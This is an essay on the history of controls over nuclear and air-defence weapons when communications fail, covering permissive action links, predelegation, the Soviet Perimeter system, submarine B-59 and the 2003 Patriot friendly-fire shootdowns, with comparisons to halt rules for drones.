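By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, some of them under allied aircraft that were ready to take off. American custodians were supposed to keep control of the weapons. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the custodians had too little control, and the committee pressed for a device then called the "Prescribed Action Link", according to a letter published by the National Security Archive. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one", in the words of a document summarised by the National Security Archive.

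A permissive action link is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon's arming system. Without the right code, the weapon stays inert, even if stolen. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Bellovin writes that the locks guard against enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but that the original concern was allies.

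Early methods were crude. In the Naval Submarine League's *ON CRIMSON TIDE*, Admiral Holland, who worked on nuclear warfare for the Navy staff in 1962–63, describes an American officer standing beside a runway and holding up a blackboard with the numerical code an allied crew needed. Headquarters kept the code and released it to the American unit only after authorising the weapon's use. Holland says this also addressed Turkish worries about arming Greek aircraft.

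Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buy suitable devices for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those with American forces. He needed extra money from Congress to do this. The Joint Chiefs had objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already. A unit under attack might have only minutes to fire and no working line to headquarters, in which case a lock would stop it from firing. Officials changed the name from "prescribed" to the friendlier "permissive", hoping to win over the services. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the programme one of the government's most urgent, but the order did not cover the long-range missiles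 in American silos. That August the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on those missiles until a feasibility report was ready.

### The dispute over the all-zero code

The Minuteman missiles did get a kind of combination lock, but whether it secured them before 1977 is disputed. The best-known allegation comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) recounts that the Strategic Air Command set the combination to eight zeros and told every crew. The launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. Robert McNamara, who as defence secretary had believed the locks were working, told Blair, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

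In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition has the code switches set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and its launch checklist has no step for entering any other code. The 1978 edition adds a step for inserting an unlock code. According to a declassified history of the command for 1977, the command made the change because it needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centre and end the centre's "independent launch capability".

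That history is strong evidence that crews already had the code, the most important part of Blair's account, because otherwise there would have been no need to remove it. The evidence that the code was eight zeros is weaker. The manuals show where the switches stood, but in the old equipment a panel supplied a "secure code" when a crew member turned a switch, so the zeros may have been a setting that released a code stored in the machinery. In either case, a crew could enable its missiles without receiving anything from outside, so the lock was no obstacle to an unauthorised launch.

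Blair believed that the command worried less about unauthorised launches than about a lock getting in the way of a wartime order. Feaver calls the general pattern the "paradox of control". When senior leaders tighten restrictions on their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, they give them more reason to find a way round the restrictions, and the leaders may never hear of it. A government that orders a halt rule for drones could face the same problem if a unit can switch the rule off in a software menu.

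The real codes arrived in 1977 because the command wanted to save money by employing fewer missile crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so it planned to let one of the two officers in each launch centre sleep during a shift. Safety rules required two alert people to watch each other, but a code that came only with the launch order could replace the second alert officer. Holland dates the decision to lock Minuteman much earlier but also links it to savings on staff, as the Air Force had cut its launch crews from four people to two. Blair had also lobbied for working locks by warning of terrorists, in letters to the Air Force, through members of Congress and in a 1977 article, though the command's history of the change concerns crew numbers.

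Locks also take work to maintain. Crews change the Minuteman codes every year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and must open each silo to do it. A visit can take up to 20 hours and needs extra guards.

### Why submarines went without locks

American missile submarines remained exempt from the locks until 1991. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), which relays a BBC report, a commission under the first President Bush then decided to extend them to the Navy, which had fitted them by 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's order.

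Physics explains part of the delay. A submerged submarine can receive only very low radio frequencies, which carry little data and need enormous transmitters on shore. It avoids replying because a transmission could reveal its position, so headquarters cannot easily tell whether a message has arrived. The Navy valued submarines because they would survive an attack that destroyed almost everything else. But if the missiles need a code, and an enemy destroys the transmitters before they send it, a surviving submarine cannot fire them.

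Officers also had other objections to locks. In the late 1980s Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game on the survival of missile submarines, warned in the Naval Submarine League's journal that a lock which made the Trident missile much less reliable would weaken its deterrent value. He also complained that advocates of locks did not understand the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers. Holland made a more practical case for the Navy, arguing that so many people had to cooperate to launch a missile from a submarine that no captain could do it alone.

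The Navy was less consistent about communications. Another article from the Naval Submarine League said that contact with submarines on alert had been "virtually unbroken" for two decades. If that was true, requiring a code would rarely have disabled a submarine in peacetime. But peacetime contact is poor evidence of what would happen after nuclear explosions had destroyed the transmitters. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) argued that flexible targeting required command posts and links that lasted as long as the weapons, and quoted a senior Pentagon official who wanted six months of endurance. That request suggests the existing links were not already secure.

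Britain never fitted such locks to its submarines. The Royal Navy resisted an attempt to introduce them in 1966, and in 1995 the government declined to tell the House of Lords whether its new Trident missiles had any, as Hansard (1995) records. According to the UK Defence Journal, the government disclosed in 2007 that British weapons had no permissive action links. Until it retired its nuclear bombs in 1998, the Royal Air Force armed them with a key and a simple lock like those on bicycles. A submarine commander can still launch with the crew's help and without a code from above. War on the Rocks distinguishes the authority to launch nuclear weapons from the ability to do so, and a British commander on patrol always has the ability but is supposed to lack the authority.

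### Orders for when the orders stop

Locks are meant to stop weapons from being fired without permission. Governments also had to decide who could give permission if the leaders were dead or out of reach. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's research, describes secret American studies that concluded a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders.

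In case orders could not arrive in time, President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, a practice usually called predelegation. He approved the principle in May 1957 and detailed instructions in 1959. According to Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001), a few top commanders could use the weapons in response to a major attack if there was no time or no way to consult the president. Eisenhower tightened the drafts himself. He thought that giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. The authority lasted only until someone could communicate with the president or a successor.

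The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", authenticated by approved procedures, and the Joint Chiefs cannot be reached. Lost communications alone therefore did not authorize a commander to retaliate. Documents from the National Security Archive show that commanders also had to make every effort to consult the president, as far as this was compatible with preserving their forces. If Soviet forces attacked American troops abroad and the president was out of reach, a commander could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not automatically against Soviet territory. Senior commanders could act without trying to consult anyone only when defending against targets over the high seas or in the upper atmosphere, such as incoming bombers.

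The plans were cruder than these limits suggest. Burr's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012) describes instructions, code-named Furtherance, for an almost automatic nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The instructions applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended a limited response against the country responsible, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old plan. All the Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day. Burr found no particular incident behind the decision, although by then the Soviet Union could retaliate on a scale that made an automatic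 full strike close to suicidal.

Each new British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board. They may order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander, so even when no orders can arrive, the commander follows a decision that a civilian made beforehand. It is hard to know when to open the safe. Forces News reports that one of several checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, and that submarines reportedly went on alert briefly in 2004, when a power cut took the station off the air for 15 minutes. The alert ended harmlessly, but if Radio 4 had been the only check, crews would have taken the power cut as a sign that the country had been destroyed.

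The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand by Western writers, which entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from retired Soviet officers, notably Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on it. In their account, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet soil for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked the links to the General Staff. If the system detected explosions and the links were dead, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that flew over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

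Some popular accounts leave out the crew and describe a machine that would launch by itself. According to the retired officers, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Their testimony is hard to check, but it fits Feaver's observation that such a system has been technically possible for decades and that every generation of strategic leaders has thought it foolhardy. The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders from 1963 until the early 1990s, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains. These rockets only relayed orders that someone had already given.

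Perimeter was fail-deadly, at least once its crew had authority, but its defenders argue that it made war by mistake less likely. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow a real attack can wait when radar shows missiles that may not exist. The bomber procedure had the opposite effect, because leaders could accept launching aircraft early when the default was not to attack. Each default, whether it looked dangerous or safe by itself, changed what leaders could do before it took effect.

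### Submarine B-59

The most famous case of a nuclear-armed crew out of contact with its superiors happened during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the Soviet Navy sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The American warship crews hunting the submarines did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October they trapped one submarine, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface.

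Three days earlier, to prevent a misunderstanding, Washington had sent other governments, including Moscow, a notice that four or five "harmless explosive sound signals" meant that a submarine should surface. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the Soviet captains later said they never received it. The signals also did not sound harmless. An American officer recalled that sailors on one destroyer had packed hand grenades into toilet roll tubes so that they would explode near the hull, according to a report posted by the National Security Archive.

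Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on B-59, gave the most dramatic account. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, the batteries are almost flat, the temperature is above 45°C and men are fainting from bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, cannot reach the General Staff. After an especially loud explosion, he orders the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouts that the war may already have started "up there". He then calms down, consults two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decides to surface.

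Other witnesses place the danger later. Arkhipov's only public account, a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive (2022) published in English, describes the submarine after it had surfaced that night. American aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on, firing cannon past the boat. Arkhipov said only that a captain in that position could have dived and taken the shooting for war, and did not mention his own role. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, later said that Savitsky did call for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get down the ladder because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

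The accounts are hard to reconcile. Burr and Blanton's *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) notes that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky had given the order Orlov described. Peace News argues that two more officers from B-59, Leonenko and Mikhailov, support Orlov's account that the order came while the submarine was still submerged. The National Security Archive reads the same two officers as confirming the order to dive from the surface. Savitsky died without giving a public account, and the others spoke decades later. The popular story that Arkhipov alone vetoed a launch is therefore more definite than the evidence supports. It is fairly well established that Savitsky was exhausted, could not contact Moscow, thought war might have begun and at least talked of using the torpedo, and that Arkhipov helped to calm him.

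The rules for using the nuclear torpedo are also unclear. The National Security Archive's documents refer to oral instructions for captains to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. On another submarine, B-130, the officer guarding the torpedo told the captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. On B-59, two other officers reportedly had to confirm a launch. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and failing equipment may have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once.

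A rule against firing the torpedo without contact with Moscow would have removed most of this danger, and a coded lock could have enforced it. But in a real war, crews that lost contact would have been unable to use the weapon, which the oral instructions seem to have been intended to prevent.

### Destroying a missile after launch

Every control described so far works before launch, or while a crew is still aboard. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and nobody can recall it. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed fitting missiles with receivers and explosive charges, so that a coded signal could destroy them in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Test missiles already carried similar equipment in case they strayed towards a town.

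A charge on the rocket would help only for the first few minutes, until the engines burned out and the warheads separated. To use the rest of the half-hour, engineers would have to put a receiver in the section that carries the warheads or in each warhead, which would add weight and another part that can fail.

The military's main objection was that an enemy might steal the signal. One stolen code could disarm the whole force in flight, when the country most needed it. Supporters replied that each missile could have its own code, and that the same cryptography protects launch orders, whose theft would be at least as bad. This is a good answer to the worry about secrecy, but it does not fully solve the "always" problem, because leaders who merely suspect a theft may doubt their own deterrent, and an enemy who believes a theft has succeeded may take more risks.

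A destruct signal is harder for an enemy to misuse than a rule that halts a weapon when contact ends. Forging the signal is extremely hard if the cryptography is good, whereas anyone with a strong enough transmitter can trigger the rule by jamming the link. But jamming can also block a genuine destruct signal, in which case the missile flies on.

The United States did not adopt the proposal for its operational missiles. It chose the cheaper precaution of aiming them at the open ocean day to day. James Miller, a Pentagon official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said a missile launched by accident or without authority would then land in the sea. This precaution works without any signal, but it helps less against a crew that knows how to load a real target before firing.

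### Who imposed the controls, and why

| Control | Who introduced it | What prompted it | Operational price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning point for bombers, 1958 | The Air Force | Fear of losing bombers on the ground | Bombers that miss the order go home |
| Locks on weapons in NATO commands, 1962 | President Kennedy, under pressure from Congress | Weak American custody at allied bases | Units cannot fire until a code arrives |
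| Limits on advance authority, 1968 | President Johnson, with the Joint Chiefs' support | No known incident; Soviet forces had grown | Commanders need to find out who attacked, and how |
| Unlock codes sent to Minuteman crews, 1977 | Strategic Air Command | A plan to save on crews | Crews cannot launch alone; yearly code changes |
| Locks for missile submarines, 1991–97 | A presidential commission | A review as the Cold War ended | A submarine that receives no code cannot fire |

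No known unauthorised launch prompted any of these controls. The Air Force adopted two of them itself, one in 1958 in return for permission to launch early and one in 1977 in return for smaller crews. Politicians imposed the locks in Europe, where foreign troops were close enough to reach the weapons and the services' assurances carried less weight. The submarine force resisted locks the longest because it had the best reason to expect that a code would not arrive. It accepted them only when the danger of a surprise Soviet attack had faded.

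### Where the comparison with drones fails

A battlefield drone may cost a few hundred dollars, and an army can lose thousands of them in a week. Changing codes every year, with 20 hours of work at each silo, is practical for a few hundred missiles but not for weapons that soldiers unpack and launch the same afternoon. Encryption would add little to the cost of a drone, but it would be expensive to distribute new keys to every unit and replace them each time the enemy captured a drone.

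Both halves of Feaver's dilemma are also weaker for drones. A mistaken drone strike can kill a family, but it will not destroy a city or set off a nuclear war, so governments will do less to prevent it. Nobody's survival depends on one drone reaching its target, and a commander can send three or try again the next day. Commanders can therefore more easily tolerate a halt rule that sometimes stops a drone by mistake, but not one that lets an enemy stop all the drones along a front by jamming them.

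Nuclear locks also have the advantage of restraining weapons that are not in use. A missile can stay locked for fifty years without anyone needing to fire it. War on the Rocks points out that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises an attack, and argues that the danger of unauthorised use grows after a first limited strike. Drones operate after authorisation, when the operator has already armed and launched them, so a lock that secures them in storage does not control what they attack when the link fails.

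Nearly all of these arrangements for lost communications left the decision to people. Eisenhower's commanders had to establish that an attack had happened, British captains have to judge whether their country has been destroyed, and even Perimeter reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker. On B-59, if Ketov's account is right, Arkhipov looked at the American ships and recognised that they were signalling. A drone that loses its link over a village has nobody aboard to take a second look, so it relies on a stored instruction and whatever its software can recognise.

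## Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses a radar, a control van and several launchers to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, soldiers sat at the controls of every battery and could double-check its targets. Within eleven days, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The battery that hit the Tornado had poor communications with its headquarters. After that loss, some units put their launchers into a state that prevented them from firing. The F/A-18 was shot down when an officer took launchers out of that state.

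### Permission to fire without headquarters

American air defenders work under one of three weapons control orders. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or when a superior orders a particular shot. Under "weapons tight", it may also fire at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. A crew that cannot identify an aircraft, such as a friendly jet whose identification equipment has failed, may therefore shoot it down under weapons free but must leave it alone under weapons tight.

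A unit that loses contact with headquarters may still be allowed to fire. An Army handbook from 2000, posted by The Black Vault, lists centralised, decentralised and autonomous modes of air-defence operation. Here "autonomous" means that a unit has lost contact with higher headquarters, however simple its weapons are. Its commander becomes responsible for controlling the weapons and engaging hostile targets within the rules of engagement, the standing instructions on what a unit may attack. Even weapons hold allows self-defence, so a crew that has heard nothing for hours can still fire at something it believes is attacking it.

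The U.S. Army knew that broken communications made mistakes more likely. Its 1997 manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, warned that the danger to friendly aircraft was "greatly magnified" in defensive operations, especially if the enemy had hit command posts. The manual also told crews to fight ballistic missiles in Patriot's automatic mode, because they would have very little time to decide.

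John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the system's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator is confused or slow, Patriot therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode, which makes automatic mode fail-deadly.

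Engineers took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft that it could mistake for missiles. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because intercepting a ballistic missile was too fast and complex for people to control each step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and according to Hawley the Army afterward trusted the automatic mode more than it deserved.

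### The loss of the Tornado

Patriot's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the American defence secretary, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's transmissions much as the Harpy does. The U.S. Army (2020) calls these the air-launched tactical missiles that most threaten air-defence radars, so a crew that sees one coming has reason to think its battery is the target.

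The fullest official account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March by Greenwich time), the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq as the second of a pair and had just begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The crew of an American Patriot battery were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query, received no answer and fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and instantly killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

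Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight path and other characteristics, including the missing reply. The criteria were broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq's weapons.

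In the identification system, called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a ground unit sends a coded radio query and the aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Such a failure might also have disabled Mode 1, so loading the codes might not have saved the aircraft, but the board judged that their absence made the accident more likely.

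The battery was operating autonomously because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links, but its crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The board believed that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. It also suspected that the missing links had made it harder for the battery to receive its Mode 1 codes. If so, poor communications had weakened the crew's ability to identify aircraft before the Tornado appeared.

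The British board put the crew's decision time at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The board had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, so its figure probably deserves more weight, but the two figures may start from different moments. Even a minute leaves little time to query headquarters through another battery's radio.

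The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose its radar and be killed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators for U.S. Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, judged the crew less harshly and concluded that the soldiers had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A rule against firing without a direct link to headquarters would have prevented this loss, but it would also have left the battery unable to defend itself.

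### Launchers on standby

The next day another Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Central Command called the Tornado and F-16 incidents "separate and distinct" but said it was considering "procedural changes", according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*.

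After the Tornado's loss, according to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so Patriot could track and classify a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

When launchers were ready, the automatic mode could fire if the crew did nothing. Putting them on standby reversed that default. Standby was not a halt rule, because no condition triggered it and people had to set it by hand. It needed no new equipment, and a battery could undo it in moments if a missile appeared.

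It is less certain how widely or when the Army adopted standby. *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley's earlier article in Armed Forces Journal (2011), says that it became standard practice in "some" units after both shootdowns, because crews wanted the second look. Central Command's findings on the F/A-18 fit Hawley's later account better, because they describe a headquarters ordering a battery "to launch status" just before it fired, which would have been unnecessary if the launchers had already been ready. But none of these accounts establishes that a senior commander imposed standby on every battery.

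### The loss of the F/A-18

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Patriot batteries near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad, were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of a news report on Central Command's findings, says two batteries told a command centre they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile. The centre ordered the battery that appeared to be under attack to launch status, and two interceptors were launched. Central Command also said soldiers had violated the procedures for reaching launch status, but its public summary did not explain how.

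In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false track on the radar, and there was no Iraqi missile. The tactical director, the officer overseeing engagements at the battalion, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a possible shot. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

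The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. A PAC-3 switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected meeting point. This one detected no ballistic missile there, but it detected White's aircraft. White radioed that he could see two missiles launching, visible as white flashes in his night-vision equipment, and tried to evade them. According to his father, they reached him in less than ten seconds. White's wingman returned safely.

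The public accounts differ on what the soldiers mistook for a missile. Central Command said that they had misidentified the F/A-18 itself, and Hawley's earlier papers also describe the aircraft as misclassified. In Hawley's 2017 account, the track was a phantom and the aircraft was nearby. The difference affects the remedy, because better IFF might help a crew that has mistaken a jet for a missile, but a phantom has no transponder to answer a query. Hawley's 2017 account is more informative, since Central Command's summary gave no reason for the misidentification, but it comes from one expert writing fourteen years later.

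Communications between battalion and battery worked well enough for the order to arrive, and the order caused the launch. The second look was supposed to come before firing, but in automatic mode there was no pause between making a launcher ready and launching. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have made the launchers ready, and an operator would then have decided whether to fire.

Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, because it judged that enough evidence was available after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. If White's father, the former combat pilot Dennis White, was right about the timing, the director had less than ten seconds to realise that the missile on the screen did not exist. Dennis White did not want anyone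 punished. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he said in a Washington Post article reposted by the AI Incident Database.

After this loss the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller for each engagement. This was much stricter than standby. A battery that lost contact could no longer fire in self-defence, and even one with good communications might not get an answer before a ballistic missile landed. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept, so the restriction's effect on missile defence remained unknown.

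### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board began studying Patriot's performance in August 2003. In its public summary, the board judged the system a substantial success against missiles. The coalition deployed up to 62 Patriot fire units, 40 of them American, and they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did.

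The difficulty was that friendly flights far outnumbered real targets. During 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Many fire units could observe the same flight, so the board estimated millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If there were three million, an error rate of one in a million would still produce three mistaken engagements.

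Hawley usually cites the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft. American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, did so. The record looks much better when measured against all flights, since Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 sorties. A pilot planning a mission would care more about the risk per flight, while an officer deciding whether to trust an automatic launch would want to know how often launch decisions had been wrong.

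The board found three main shortcomings. Mode 4 identification had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared information less well than people tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a weak connection even to its battalion headquarters. Patriot's largely automatic operating method suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control over engagements. The last would require changes to software, displays and training.

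Its advice would not have prevented every error. A safe corridor protects an aircraft only if the battery's crew knows where the corridor is, and a crew that has lost communications may not have the latest map. Giving operators more control depends on their being able to recognise a mistake in time, and the two shootdowns had made that doubtful.

### Crews who supervise a machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigations, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched Patriot training and operations. The team traced the crews' behaviour to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

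The team called the first problem undisciplined automation. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to people, without checking whether people could handle it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training and procedures did not account for this. The second problem was automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations. The Army had encouraged it by teaching crews to trust the system without question and often assigning inexperienced soldiers to key positions.

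Taking over from an automated system is hard even for a capable operator. Someone who has watched a screen for hours loses track of the wider situation and takes longer to notice problems. Operators also get little practice at the task they would have to take over. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Pentagon required positive human control over such weapons, but Hawley found that officials could consider "a warm body" at the control station enough to meet the requirement.

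Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode since the early 1990s, so he was not a neutral observer. Two shootdowns are also too few to measure how often crews fail. But the Army's board reached a similar conclusion, calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement. Hawley also reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent" when soldiers tested new Patriot software about three years after the war.

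The crew of the USS Gettysburg, an American cruiser, made a comparable mistake in December 2024, when they fired two missiles at two friendly Super Hornets over the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes an investigation that found that the shootdown was entirely avoidable and that the captain had little awareness of the situation. The investigation blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, and having a crew does not remove these problems.

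### Whether the Army accepted a halt

Patriot's controls changed repeatedly after the Tornado's loss:

| Arrangement | What leads to a launch | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode, launchers ready | The software classifies a target as a threat and no operator stops it | Patriot fires |
| Automatic mode, launchers on standby | Someone returns a launcher to ready while the software has a target | No launch |
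| Air Force permission, after 2 April 2003 | A controller authorises the engagement | No launch |
| Weapon Safe, added later | An operator consents to the engagement | No launch |

One can read this history as evidence that an army will accept a halt once its weapons have killed people on its own side. At least some units adopted standby within days, while Iraq was still firing missiles. The Army later added a feature to Patriot called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. Armed Forces Journal says this has the effect of standby without its drawbacks. The Air Force's restriction lasted even longer, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits were still in force.

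Calls for restraint also came from outside the Army. In April 2003 Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that crews who could not tell missiles from aircraft needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". As with the nuclear locks in Europe, the strictest control came from an authority above the units that operated under it. The Air Force was responsible for aircraft that Patriot might hit, while soldiers on the ground would suffer most if Patriot failed to stop a missile.

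On a less favourable reading, the launchers stayed on standby only until a missile seemed to be coming. The F/A-18 was lost about ten days after the Tornado, when an officer responded to an apparent attack by bringing the launchers back to ready. In Central Command's summary, the command centre had to launch an interceptor quickly, which supports this reading. Hawley's account supports it less well, because in that version the director had not yet decided to fire. The safeguard would then have failed because the order to ready the launchers also led them to fire, which the officer who gave it did not expect.

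Neither account suggests that standby was meant to stop Patriot from intercepting real ballistic missiles. It was meant to make people check before firing, so bringing the launchers to ready for a suspected missile was consistent with its purpose. The failure was that nobody got the chance to check. The F/A-18 shootdown is therefore weak evidence that soldiers will discard a halt under threat, but good evidence that they will lift one quickly, perhaps without understanding the consequences.

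The Army also accepted these restrictions under favourable conditions. Patriot had to engage only nine ballistic missiles, and nearly all the aircraft around it were friendly. Hawley and the Defense Science Board both accept that a heavy missile attack may require much more automation, and American policy on autonomous weapons later exempted defensive systems of this kind. A brigade attacked by dozens of missiles an hour would have found it much harder to tolerate standby, and even harder to tolerate waiting for an Air Force controller's permission.

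An enemy could trigger a drone's lost-link halt by jamming, but Iraq could not force a Patriot battery into standby that way. A battery could also leave standby at will, which was both an advantage and a weakness. The rules for restoring a weapon's permission to fire therefore need as much care as the rule that stops it. In the F/A-18's case such procedures existed, but according to Central Command soldiers violated them.

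## The American rule on lost communications, 2012 to 2026

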